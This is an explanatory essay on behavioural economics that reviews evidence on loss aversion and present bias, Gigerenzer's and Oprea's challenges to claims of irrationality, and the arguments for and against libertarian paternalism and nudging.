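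People who knew more about a product or had more experience of it were less loss averse, but people at every level of knowledge were loss averse to some degree. This counts against the inertia explanation, in which people turn down bets because that is a way of doing nothing. Mrkva and colleagues argued that if inertia were the cause, experience should strengthen people's attachment to what they have, and so make them look more loss averse.

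Estimates of average loss aversion vary considerably. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and got an average k of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two earlier meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt got 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, from 33 studies of brand choice, and Walasek, Mullett and Stewart got 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles.

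These differences can change the choice in the coin toss described earlier. If the other 1992 estimates stay the same, a person refuses to risk losing $100 for a chance to win $150 when k is above about 1.32. She would clearly refuse at Brown and colleagues' average but narrowly accept at 1.31.

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, a 2024 paper by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, reports a survey of 3,000 people, representative of US adults, that used real money. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted bets that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies, mostly of students in laboratories, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of people were loss averse, and the experts the researchers consulted had expected a similar result.

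The endowment effect has held up better than its usual explanation, loss aversion. In *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) offered lottery tickets to 4,000 American adults and found that people demanded more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy it. If loss aversion caused this gap, the most loss-averse people should have shown the largest gaps. They found little sign of that, even though they measured loss aversion in three ways and corrected for careless answers.

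Caution is an alternative explanation that fits their results. Someone who thinks a ticket is worth between $3 and $6, but is unsure where in that range, may refuse to sell for less than $6 or pay more than $3, even if she doesn't dislike losses more than she likes gains. The role of loss aversion remains an open question, because a study of German-speaking car buyers found that those who were more loss averse about bets also had larger endowment effects for a physical object.

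### Present bias

Delay can make people reverse their own plans. People with present bias give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, so a plan that looked good in advance can look bad when the time comes. In the standard model, a person may care less about next year than about today, but she discounts each further period by the same factor, δ (delta), so the passing of time alone never changes her mind.

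The Harvard economist David Laibson popularised a simple amendment in 1997. It adds a second factor, β (beta), that applies to everything except the present. If u₀ is today's benefit or cost, u₁ tomorrow's, and so on, the person maximises:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β is 1, this is the standard model. When β is below 1, everything in the future shrinks compared with today.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 1, and a person has a tax form to fill in. Doing so takes 6 units of effort that day and brings a refund worth 8 units later. Yesterday, both the effort and the refund were in the future, so the plan was worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, and she decided to do the form today. Today the effort counts in full, so doing the form is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4. Doing it tomorrow again looks worth 1.4, so she puts it off.

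If she doesn't foresee this, she may put off the form indefinitely while sincerely planning to do it. If she does, she may want to bind herself in advance, perhaps by promising a friend $50 if she misses the deadline. Save More Tomorrow avoids both present bias and loss aversion by taking the extra savings only from future pay rises.

As long as she can wait without penalty, any β below 1 makes her put the form off. On the last day to claim the refund, she fills in the form only if her β is above 0.75, so it matters how far below 1 people's β is. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang combined 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. At 0.82 she would fill in the form on the last day, but at 0.66 she would miss the deadline. The estimates also showed signs of publication bias, and correcting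 for it raised the average for money to 0.87.

In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2021), Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer examined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all using a method in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. They too found less present bias for money than for other rewards, although the gap narrowed once they allowed for selective reporting.

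The difference probably arises because people can save and borrow money, so they can spend it before or after they receive it. A person's choice between $20 now and $22 next week may therefore reflect her bank balance rather than impatience. She cannot save or borrow an hour of tedious work in the same way.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared choices about effort and money directly in *Working over Time* (2015). Their participants divided dull computer tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between different dates, and some could revise the division when the first date arrived. The estimated β was about 0.89 for effort and 0.97 for money. Participants who postponed more of the work were more likely to want a way of committing themselves in advance. However, the estimate for effort is well above the 0.7 in the example, and someone with a β of 0.89 would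 put off the tax form but still fill it in on the last day.

### The original anomalies, thirty years later

Thaler wrote about many of these findings in journal columns called "Anomalies", which he turned into a book in 1992. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas (2025) reprinted most of the columns with updates on later evidence. They also repeated the main experiments with online participants and, where possible, reran the columns' market-data analyses on later years.

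The book takes its name from a mistake that bidders make in auctions. In one experiment, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' average guess of a jar's value was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. The person who most overestimates a jar's value tends to win it, so sensible bidders would lower their bids.

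Thaler and Imas report no sign of a replication crisis in the topics they cover. They say the endowment effect and loss aversion held up, as well as hyperbolic discounting, the broader family of models that β and δ belong to. Imas says he repeated classic experiments with his students for nearly a decade and never saw one fail. In Chicago Booth's extract from the book, the two add that raising the stakes often makes the anomalies bigger.

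Critics of loss aversion would find this verdict too favourable, mostly for reasons that a replication cannot address. Gal and Rucker accept that owners ask high prices for their mugs but deny that loss aversion is the reason. The choice of topics also made a good result more likely. Thaler originally picked large anomalies, and he and Imas left out some columns, including one on seasonal patterns in share prices that nobody could explain.

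Another reason for doubt is that Thaler and Imas recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. According to figures cited by Chapman, Dean and colleagues, only 11 per cent of Prolific participants have no more than a high-school education, compared with 38 per cent of American adults. Loss aversion could therefore replicate on Prolific and still be much less common in the wider population, as the survey of 3,000 Americans suggests.

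Thaler and Imas acknowledge that the size of these effects varies across settings. In a discussion of the book summarised in Markus' Academy's *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, they said that researchers do not yet understand why some people are more loss averse than others. A designer using loss aversion to steer people therefore cannot assume that a warning about losses will work on everyone, or even on most people.

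## Do the findings show that people are irrational?

People who think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller break a rule of probability. Whether that makes them irrational depends on whether the rule is a sensible standard for someone with little time and information, and on whether breaking it harms them.

Several researchers have offered kinder explanations of this and similar findings. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that simple rules often beat elaborate ones in the settings where people use them. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths, who build computer models of thinking, see many errors as a consequence of saving mental effort. The economist Ryan Oprea argues that people misvalue gambles largely because the calculations are complicated.

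### When simple rules predict better

Gigerenzer judges a heuristic by how well it works in a particular environment, and calls this standard ecological rationality. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, illustrate it with "take-the-best", a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using this rule:

1. goes through clues in order of how reliably each one picks out the larger city;
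2. stops at the first clue that separates the two, for example that only one has a top-division football team;
3. picks that city and ignores everything else she knows.

The usual statistical method, multiple regression, gives every clue a weight and adds them up. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared it with take-the-best on 20 sets of data, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They tuned each method on half the data and tested it on the other half. Take-the-best got 71 per cent of the new comparisons right and regression got 68 per cent, although take-the-best looked up only 2.4 clues on average and regression 7.7. Regression did better only on the data used for tuning.

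A standard result in statistics explains how this can happen:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer. Variance measures how much the answers change from one sample of data to the next, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. Suppose a simple forecasting rule is 2 degrees too cold on average and its forecasts have a variance of 1. Leaving noise aside, its average squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. A flexible rule with no bias but a variance of 9 has an average squared error of 9, so the biased rule forecasts better.

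Gigerenzer and Brighton showed this trade-off with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 days. More flexible curves matched the sample more closely, but a fairly simple curve best predicted the temperatures on other days. Very flexible curves predicted badly because they also followed chance warm and cold spells in the sample.

Take-the-best is not always the most accurate method. Gigerenzer and Brighton built one artificial environment in which it had no bias but still predicted less accurately than a more elaborate version of itself. The argument also applies only to predictions from limited data, so it does not justify the usual answer to the Linda problem, where logic alone determines which statement is more likely.

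### One medical test in two formats

Gigerenzer also argues that researchers often pose problems in a form that makes the answer hard to see. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a disease. A test is positive for 90 per cent of those who have it and 9 per cent of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease?

In percentages, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 = 9 per cent

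Natural frequencies express the same information as counts of people:

- Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of them test positive.
- Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive.
- So 98 people test positive, and 9 of those 98 have the disease, which is again 9 per cent.

This version is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is.

Using natural frequencies helps a good deal, but most people still get the answer wrong. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis in which an average of 4 per cent of people solved such problems in percentages and 24 per cent solved them in natural frequencies. In their own experiment, many participants translated the counts back into probabilities, perhaps because schools teach probabilities, and then failed to solve the problem.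 Medical students did better than average in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, where natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 7 to 45 per cent.

Teaching can improve people's reasoning more than a change of format does. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer, 2018) reports that only 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to convert probabilities into counts, 87 per cent could.

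However, the training itself may matter more than whether it uses natural frequencies. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students’ estimation*, randomly assigned 231 South Korean medical students to a 15-minute video about either natural frequencies or the conditional probability formula. Immediately afterwards, the two groups got 87 and 86 per cent of multiple-choice questions right. A month later, among students who had never studied the topic before the training, the frequency group scored 75 per cent and the formula group scored 59 per cent.

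Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer thinks that human minds evolved to keep track of how often things happen. Others think that counts simply make it easier to see that the 9 ill people are among the 98 who test positive. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) treats the two accounts as complementary. On either account, a hospital whose patients misread test results should start by rewriting its leaflet to use counts.

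### Do researchers see biases that are not there?

Gigerenzer accuses behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors where people make only random ones or none. His strongest example comes from basketball. Players and coaches believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich and colleagues had 26 players at Cornell University take 100 shots each. They found evidence of a hot hand in only one player and concluded that it was an illusion.

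Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo later found a mistake in the reasoning. Toss a fair coin four times, and look only at tosses that come straight after two heads. Six of the 16 possible sequences contain such a toss:

| Sequence | Share of heads straight after two heads |
|---|---|
| HHHH | 100% |
| HHHT | 50% |
| HHTH | 0% |
| HHTT | 0% |
| THHH | 100% |
| THHT | 0% |

The average is 42 per cent, even though the coin is fair. The distortion is smaller in a series of 100 shots but does not disappear. A player who seems to score equally often after hits and after misses is therefore doing better after hits than expected by chance. Using the right comparison, Miller and Sanjurjo found that a hot hand raised players' success rate by 11 percentage points.

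Gigerenzer makes a similar point about a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. The students seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, but random error alone can produce this pattern, because it pulls estimates towards the middle. When Ralph Hertwig and colleagues repeated the study and sorted the causes by people's estimates instead of by the true figures, the pattern reversed, and people seemed to underestimate the causes they thought were rare. Random error cannot explain every mistake of this kind, though, because it would not lead most people to think gun murders are more common than gun suicides.

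Gigerenzer's defence of people's intuitions about coins is weaker. Most people think heads-heads-tails is more likely than heads-heads-heads. He points out that in four tosses, heads-heads-tails appears at least once in 4 of the 16 possible sequences, and heads-heads-heads in 3. But in 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked about the exact order of births in families with six children, and every order is equally likely if boys and girls are equally likely. Gigerenzer accepts that the intuition is wrong when the run fills the whole sequence.

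Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer's earlier criticisms in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996). They argued that people also make large and systematic errors when they judge frequencies, such as when they estimate the number of seven-letter words in a novel. Gigerenzer replied in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996) that his main complaints were about their standards for identifying errors and about heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing".

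The complaint about standards rests partly on a dispute among statisticians. Some hold that probabilities apply only to events that can repeat, so the probability that one particular woman is a bank teller has no meaning. According to *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, Gigerenzer objects to researchers who take a standard for granted, but does not deny that there are right and wrong answers about single cases. The dispute does little to excuse the students who bet on the feminist bank teller, because whatever "probable" means, that bet can win only if the bet on the bank teller also wins.

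The way experimenters set up a problem affects how well people do. In *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), Gigerenzer recalls repeating the engineer-lawyer experiment with participants drawing the personality sketches from a real urn. These participants mostly took the proportions of engineers and lawyers into account. He suggests that people in the original experiment had doubted that the sketches were drawn at random. Kahneman and Tversky had in fact made those sketches up.

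Researchers may also have formed too negative a view of human judgement from what they read. Hertwig (2023), in *The real cause of our complicity*, cites a 1984 finding that articles reporting poor judgement received about six times as many citations as those reporting good judgement.

### Errors as a way of saving effort

Lieder and Griffiths call their approach resource rationality. They assume that a person uses whichever way of thinking, h, gives the highest value of:

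expected benefit of the resulting choice − cost of thinking with h

This can explain why people stay too close to an anchor. Suppose someone starts from an anchor that is 100 units too high, and each second of thought halves the remaining error. Each unit of error costs her 1 cent, and she would give up 10 cents to avoid a second of thinking. The first second saves her 50 cents, the second 25 cents and the third 12.5 cents. A fourth would save only 6.25 cents, so she stops when her guess is 12.5 units too high. Her answer is biased towards the anchor, but thinking for longer would leave her worse off.

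If this is right, people should adjust further when mistakes are penalised more heavily. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues found this in experiments published in 2018, and also that people adjusted less when taking time was penalised more heavily. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, however, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

A defender of resource rationality could reply that those participants knew so little about African countries that further thought would not have helped. Such replies are why critics worry that the theory can fit anything. In the example above, a guess 25 units too high would be just as rational if a second of effort cost 15 cents. The theory is testable only when researchers measure the cost of thinking separately or predict what happens when they change it.

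Simon's objection to Stigler's theory of search also applies here, because choosing the best way to think is itself a hard problem. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution and experience can find good strategies without conscious calculation. But in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, Bossaerts (2026) reports that people do not seem to set aside extra effort in advance for choices that will be hard.

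For policy, the approach supports leaving people alone when little is at stake. When more is at stake, a designer can help by making the better choice easier to work out, but simply urging people to think harder could make them worse off.

### Oprea's boxes

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether the patterns behind prospect theory appear even when there is no risk. He described each lottery as 100 boxes, and a participant would receive the contents of one box opened at random. Each lottery also had a "mirror" with the same boxes, which paid the total contents divided by 100. When 10 boxes held $25 and 90 were empty, the mirror always paid $2.50, so nobody had a reason to value it at more or less.

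On average, participants overvalued mirrors with few full boxes and undervalued those with many, much as they did with lotteries. Participants who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payout. Oprea concluded that people misvalue lotteries largely because it is hard to work out what a lottery is worth. If so, people who overpay for a long shot are often making a mistake rather than showing a taste for risk, and a designer could help them by stating what each option pays on average.

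Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu dispute this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of Oprea's participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21 per cent of all participants also gave incoherent answers, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. For example, some valued a 10 per cent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 per cent chance.

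Confusion can produce Oprea's pattern by itself. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea replied that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along. Even among participants with no wrong answers, the average valuation of mirrors was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors about mirrors still correlated with departures about lotteries. He argued that the median does not show this because many people in that group valued mirrors exactly right. About three-quarters of those who erred did so in the direction he expected.

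That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nine-tenths of random answers between nothing and $25 would also be too high for a mirror worth $2.50. Wu's later experiment avoids this problem by having people choose between two options instead of naming a value. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. This suggests that risk itself matters, although only half of them took the lottery with a 10 per cent chance.

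The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. In his *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea says he does not reject prospect theory as a description of what people do. He is asking whether it describes their preferences or their mistakes. A designer needs to know which, because someone who dislikes risk may be right to pay extra to avoid it.

### Costly mistakes outside the laboratory

Gigerenzer doubts that biases do people much harm. He, Hal Arkes and Hertwig searched the published research for evidence of harm, including more than 100 studies of people with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In theory, a trader could charge such a person for one swap after another until her money ran out, but they found no study in which this happened. Gigerenzer acknowledges that a lack of evidence of harm does not prove that there is none.

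Field studies have found some large costs. In 2017 Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor published a study of 23,894 employees at a large American company who chose from a menu of health plans. The plans differed only in premiums and in how much of the medical bills employees paid themselves. Many plans were dominated, meaning that another plan on the menu was cheaper whatever happened to the employee's health.

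Suppose one plan costs $1,000 a year and has a $1,000 deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts paying. An otherwise identical plan costs $1,600 and has a $500 deductible. Someone who chooses the second plan pays $600 more in premiums to save at most $500 in medical bills, so she loses at least $100 even in a year of serious illness.

Most of the employees chose a dominated plan, and the extra spending came to 24 per cent of their premiums. Most did not switch to a better plan the next year. No attitude to risk can justify these choices. The effort of comparing plans may explain some of them, but employees on low incomes were more likely to choose dominated plans, even though a given loss matters more to them.

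Professionals make costly mistakes too. According to Markus' Academy, Imas and colleagues compared institutional investors' trades with random alternatives. The shares the investors bought did better than others they could have bought, but when they sold, they would have done much better by picking a holding at random. Imas attributes this to limited attention, as investors tended to sell shares whose price had recently moved a lot. The same people were skilled at one decision and worse than chance at another, so an overall judgement of whether they are rational would leave out what an adviser needs to know.

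What the insurance study means for an employer depends on why employees chose badly:

- **If they could not see what the plans would cost them,** the employer should reformat the menu and show the total cost of each plan in a healthy year and in a bad one.
- **If the menu was too complicated,** the employer should simplify it. In follow-up experiments, however, Bhargava and colleagues found that the number of plans was not the main problem, and that many people did not understand how insurance works.
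- **If comparing plans took more effort than it was worth,** the employer could leave the menu alone, but a loss of 24 per cent of premiums makes this hard to defend.
- **If they would choose badly even with clear information,** the employer could correct the mistake by making a cheaper plan the default or by removing the dominated ones.

An employer can justify removing a dominated plan without knowing anything about an employee's health or attitude to risk. Most choices, such as how much to save for retirement, are harder to judge.

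## How is the case for steering people without forcing them argued?

In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) argued that employers should steer employees towards saving for retirement, as long as employees can easily refuse, even though employers cannot know how much each person ought to save. The five-page paper was for economists. Sunstein and Thaler published a longer version for lawyers the same year, with legal examples and replies to critics.

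### The argument, step by step

Both articles call a policy paternalistic if it aims to influence people's choices in a way that makes those same people better off. The argument for such policies can be set out in six steps:

1. People sometimes make choices that they would change if they had full information, unlimited ability to calculate and perfect self-control.
2. In many areas they have no settled preference before they see the options.
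3. The presentation of the options therefore affects what they choose.
4. Someone has to present the options in one way or another, so some influence is unavoidable.
5. A presentation that makes people better off is preferable to one that harms them or affects them arbitrarily.
6. Designers should therefore choose the presentation that makes people better off, and let anyone who disagrees choose something else at little cost.

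The articles cite Benartzi and Thaler's study of pension investments as evidence that people choose badly. Employees saw forecasts of their retirement income from three portfolios labelled A, B and C. One was their own, and the others copied the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20 per cent preferred their own portfolio to the median one.

A study of road safety by Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes suggests that people can lack settled preferences. The researchers asked one group whether they would pay £25 for a lower risk of death or injury, and another group whether they would pay £75. They then raised or lowered the sum to find the least and the most each person might pay. People who started at £25 would pay at most £149 to cut the yearly risk of death by 4 in 100,000, while those who started at £75 would pay at least £232. If people had known what safety was worth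 to them, the two ranges should have overlapped.

People's preferences are unsettled only within limits. Sunstein and Thaler accept that ordinary workers would not want to save 30 per cent of their pay, and that few people would eat asparagus ice cream just because it was the default.

People can also have a clear preference and fail to act on it. When a change in American tax law let employees pay for parking out of untaxed income, the University of Chicago moved everyone to the cheaper arrangement unless they objected. Sunstein and Thaler suspected that if the university had asked for a form instead, many professors, probably including themselves, would never have returned it. It is much easier for the designer to justify doing what people already want than deciding what is good for them when they have no settled preference.

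### The cafeteria

The main example in both articles is a cafeteria whose director notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She has to put something first. Suppose that 30 of her 100 customers always take fruit, 30 always take cake, and 40 take whichever they reach first. Then 70 customers take fruit if it comes first, but only 30 do if cake comes first.

Thaler and Sunstein think she should choose the order that makes her customers best off, which here means putting the fruit first. The 30 cake eaters would only have to walk a few steps further. She could instead choose the order at random, but she would still influence the other 40 customers, and what they ate would depend on chance. Or she could try to make her customers as fat as possible, which nobody would defend.

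Most opponents of paternalism would tell the person arranging the food to give customers what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler reply that this is harder than it sounds. In the example, 40 customers would choose fruit from one arrangement and cake from the other, so there is no fact about what those customers would choose on their own.

The director could also maximise profit. Sunstein and Thaler reject this goal for canteens in schools, dormitories and some companies, where customers have few alternatives. A cafeteria with competitors has to sell food that people will buy, but it may still have considerable freedom over the order in which it displays the food. Its customers may also come to like food that they would not have picked in advance.

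### Selecting an option

Where possible, a designer should compare how much each arrangement would help and harm people. She cannot rely on asking what they would pay for each one, because their answers may depend on the current default. Automatic enrolment in a pension helps some employees by starting their saving earlier, but harms others who are short of cash and don't get round to opting out. Sunstein and Thaler expected the gains to exceed the losses, but became less confident once they considered the contribution rate. A typical default was 3 per cent of pay, and some employees would have chosen more if they had enrolled themselves.

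When a full comparison is impractical, they suggest three rules of thumb:

- Choose what most people would pick if they had to make an explicit choice. This fails if their choice depends on the default.
- Require everyone to choose. This suits a designer who does not know what is best, but annoys people who would rather not decide.
- Choose the default that the fewest people leave. Suppose 10 per cent of drivers opt out when the state presumes that they will donate their organs, and 30 per cent opt in when it presumes that they won't. The first default is better by this test.

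Inertia keeps most people with whichever default they are given, but the last rule is still useful because inertia affects both defaults. The comparison is misleading, however, if one form is harder to find or fill in than the other.

A designer also must decide how many options to offer. In the standard model, extra options cannot make anyone worse off, except through the effort of choosing. Sunstein and Thaler doubted this after Sweden let people invest part of their social security contributions in any of 456 funds and urged them to choose for themselves. The most popular fund, with about 4 per cent of the market, invested mainly in technology shares that had recently risen sharply.

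They would offer more options when people know what they like, as with ice cream, and fewer when people cannot tell how an option will affect them, as when choosing a mix of investment funds. Variety matters more when tastes differ strongly. Hotels offer smoking and non-smoking rooms but seldom a choice of mattress, because one kind suits most guests well enough. Some people also enjoy choosing more than others, and one author likes reading a wine list while the other finds it intolerable.

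### Helping people who err at little cost to others

Colin Camerer and colleagues made a closely related proposal in 2003 in *Regulation for Conservatives*. They called it asymmetric paternalism because it greatly benefits people who make mistakes and costs those who don't very little. A rule passes their test if:

pB − (1 − p)C − I + ΔΠ > 0

Here p is the share of people who err, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. I is the cost per person of running the rule, and ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits per person.

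Since 1972, for example, a federal rule in the United States has let people cancel door-to-door purchases within three days. Suppose that 20 per cent of buyers bought on impulse and would each gain $100 by cancelling, while the delay costs every other buyer $2. The paperwork costs $3 per sale, and firms lose $5 per sale. The rule then produces a net gain per buyer of:

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 2 − 3 − 5 = $10.40

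If only 5 per cent bought on impulse and the other figures stayed the same, the rule would produce a net loss of $4.90. Showing in a laboratory that people can be impulsive is therefore not enough to justify the rule. Regulators also need to know how many buyers act on impulse and how much it costs them. Sunstein and Thaler think such waiting periods make most sense when people rarely face a decision and are likely to be emotional when they do.

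The two proposals can lead to different conclusions. Removing a health plan that always costs more than another would pass Camerer's test, because it would not hurt careful employees. But a strict libertarian paternalist would object, because employees could no longer choose that plan.

### Does unavoidable influence justify deliberate influence?

Thaler and Sunstein define a policy as paternalistic if it is meant to influence people's choices for their own good. When they call paternalism unavoidable, however, they mean only that "effects on individual choices" are unavoidable. A cafeteria director who draws lots to decide the order of the food affects what people eat without trying to improve it, so by their own definition she is not a paternalist.

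Their better argument is that the alternatives are worse. If some dish has to come first, few people would want the order chosen at random when the director could try to choose one that helps diners. This is persuasive as long as she has a reasonable idea of what would help.

The law professor Gregory Mitchell replied in a 2005 article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is an Oxymoron*. He argued that Sunstein and Thaler had exaggerated how unavoidable such influence is, because designers can often help people overcome their biases instead of using those biases to steer them.

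Sunstein and Thaler considered two ways to avoid steering people, which were requiring them to choose and giving them information. An employer that makes everyone choose overrides the wishes of those who would rather not choose. The way information is presented can also influence decisions. In a study by Benartzi and Thaler, employees split imaginary pension savings between two funds. They put about 40 per cent into shares after seeing yearly returns, but 90 per cent after seeing 30-year returns calculated from the same figures.

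Even if designers cannot eliminate their influence, they can often reduce it. An employer could show both sets of returns, for example, which would still affect what employees chose but would push them less in one direction.

Many of the measures that Thaler and Sunstein favour are also optional. The director has to put some dish first, but she does not have to move the desserts to another part of the room so that customers must get up again to fetch one. The articles defend moving them because it would help people who would eat a dessert in front of them but could resist one further away. An employer can also run a pension without offering Save More Tomorrow. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says that optional nudges are "often an excellent idea". Whether he is right depends on the results of each nudge, which we cannot infer from the fact that some influence is unavoidable.

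### From the cafeteria to the state

Some libertarians object to steering by governments but not by companies. Sunstein and Thaler answer that governments also have to set defaults. If an employment contract does not mention dismissal, the law must either let the employer dismiss the worker at will or require a good reason.

Such legal defaults can affect how much people value a right. In one experiment, law students imagined that state law guaranteed them two weeks of holiday, and said they would give up a median of $6,000 in salary for two more. Other students imagined that the law gave them the extra two weeks unless they agreed to waive them, and wanted a median of $13,000 to do so.

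Critics object that governments face less competition than cafeterias and that interest groups may influence officials. Sunstein and Thaler accept both points but argue that the freedom to opt out protects people from officials' bad decisions. In a post quoted on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein called government error "a strong reason for respecting freedom of choice".

This is a good answer where a contract leaves a gap, since a court has to fill it. It is less convincing when a government orders all employers to enrol their staff automatically, because the government could have left the decision to employers. Customers who dislike a cafeteria can also eat elsewhere, but citizens who reject a government's default still live under that government.

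### Is an easy way out enough for a libertarian?

How easily people can choose otherwise varies a great deal among the measures that Sunstein and Thaler discuss.

| Measure | How people can choose otherwise |
|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in a pension | Fill in a form |
| Protection from age discrimination, which American workers can waive when they retire | Sign a waiver after written advice to see a lawyer and at least 21 days to consider it, with seven days to withdraw |
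| Protection from dismissal without good cause, under a model American law | Agree to give it up in return for severance pay of a month's salary per year worked if dismissed |
| Compulsory motorcycle helmets | Ride without one and risk a fine |

They count the first three as libertarian paternalism and the helmet law as coercion, but admit that the line between the two is thin. The required severance pay is a substantial cost, so the third measure would not qualify as a nudge under their 2008 definition. The 2003 articles therefore defend a wider range of policies than nudges.

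Some critics expect mild measures to lead to harsher ones. The economist Glen Whitman argued in Cato Unbound, an online debate journal, that academic articles on the new paternalism contain proposals ranging "from mild to downright intrusive". Sunstein and Thaler's main reply is that there is little danger while people can easily opt out. They add that if officials lack the self-control to stop at mild measures, other people probably lack self-control too. But the first reply holds only as long as opting out stays easy, and officials could still go too far even if the second is right.

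Other libertarians object to making welfare the goal. Mitchell argued that a libertarian who had to set a default would choose the one that best protected liberty, even if another did more for welfare. Someone with this view can accept all the evidence on bias. Klein (2004) complained that people wrongly think libertarians assume everyone is rational. Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge that some opponents value free choice for its own sake, but say it would be "fanatical" to let that value override everything else in the cases they discuss. They think letting people opt out easily shows enough respect for free choice.

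Rebonato (2014), in *A Critical Assessment of Libertarian Paternalism*, questions whether people can really opt out of a nudge. He distinguishes between being able to reverse it in theory and in practice. If people are as prone to inertia as Thaler and Sunstein believe, many will stay with a default that does not suit them, even if the opt-out form is simple.

Sunstein and Thaler argued that employees who felt tricked into saving too much might make the effort to opt out, and that because few do, most are probably content. Their own parking example weakens this argument. They predicted that professors would keep overpaying for parking rather than return a form, so people can evidently stay with a default they dislike.

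In his later essay, Sunstein argues that some people choose not to choose, and that letting someone else decide for them respects their wishes. That is true of an employee who knows about the pension and is happy to let her employer handle it, but not of one who never noticed she had a choice. An employer could find out how common each case is by asking enrolled staff whether they know they can opt out of the pension.

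### Are reminders and information paternalistic?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that giving people information or good reasons is not paternalistic, because it treats them as capable of deciding for themselves. They were more concerned about nudges that exploit flaws in people's decision-making.

In *Nudging and Its Discontents*, Sunstein (2026) gives a satellite navigation device as an example of a nudge. It is not paternalistic by Hausman and Welch's standard, since the driver picks the destination and can ignore the directions. Sunstein distinguishes educative nudges, such as labels, warnings and reminders, from architectural ones, such as automatic enrolment, but considers both paternalistic when they make up for a person's bias or lack of information.

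The dispute is partly about what the word "paternalistic" means, but it affects what the evidence can support. If reminders are not paternalistic, their popularity is no argument for defaults that steer inattentive people.

But information can also steer people. Patients are far more likely to agree to an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients are alive five years later than when told that 10 per cent are dead. A surgeon who gives both figures is mainly informing her patient, but one who gives only the first because she favours the operation is steering him.

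### Conly's case for bans

The philosopher Sarah Conly thinks Thaler and Sunstein do not go far enough. In her book *Against Autonomy*, she argues that if people predictably make choices that damage their lives, the state should sometimes take those choices away. As Sunstein summarises her position, a ban is justified when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and freedom of choice does not automatically override that comparison. The legal scholars Ryan Bubb and Richard Pildes similarly accuse libertarian paternalists of not following their own evidence to its conclusion.

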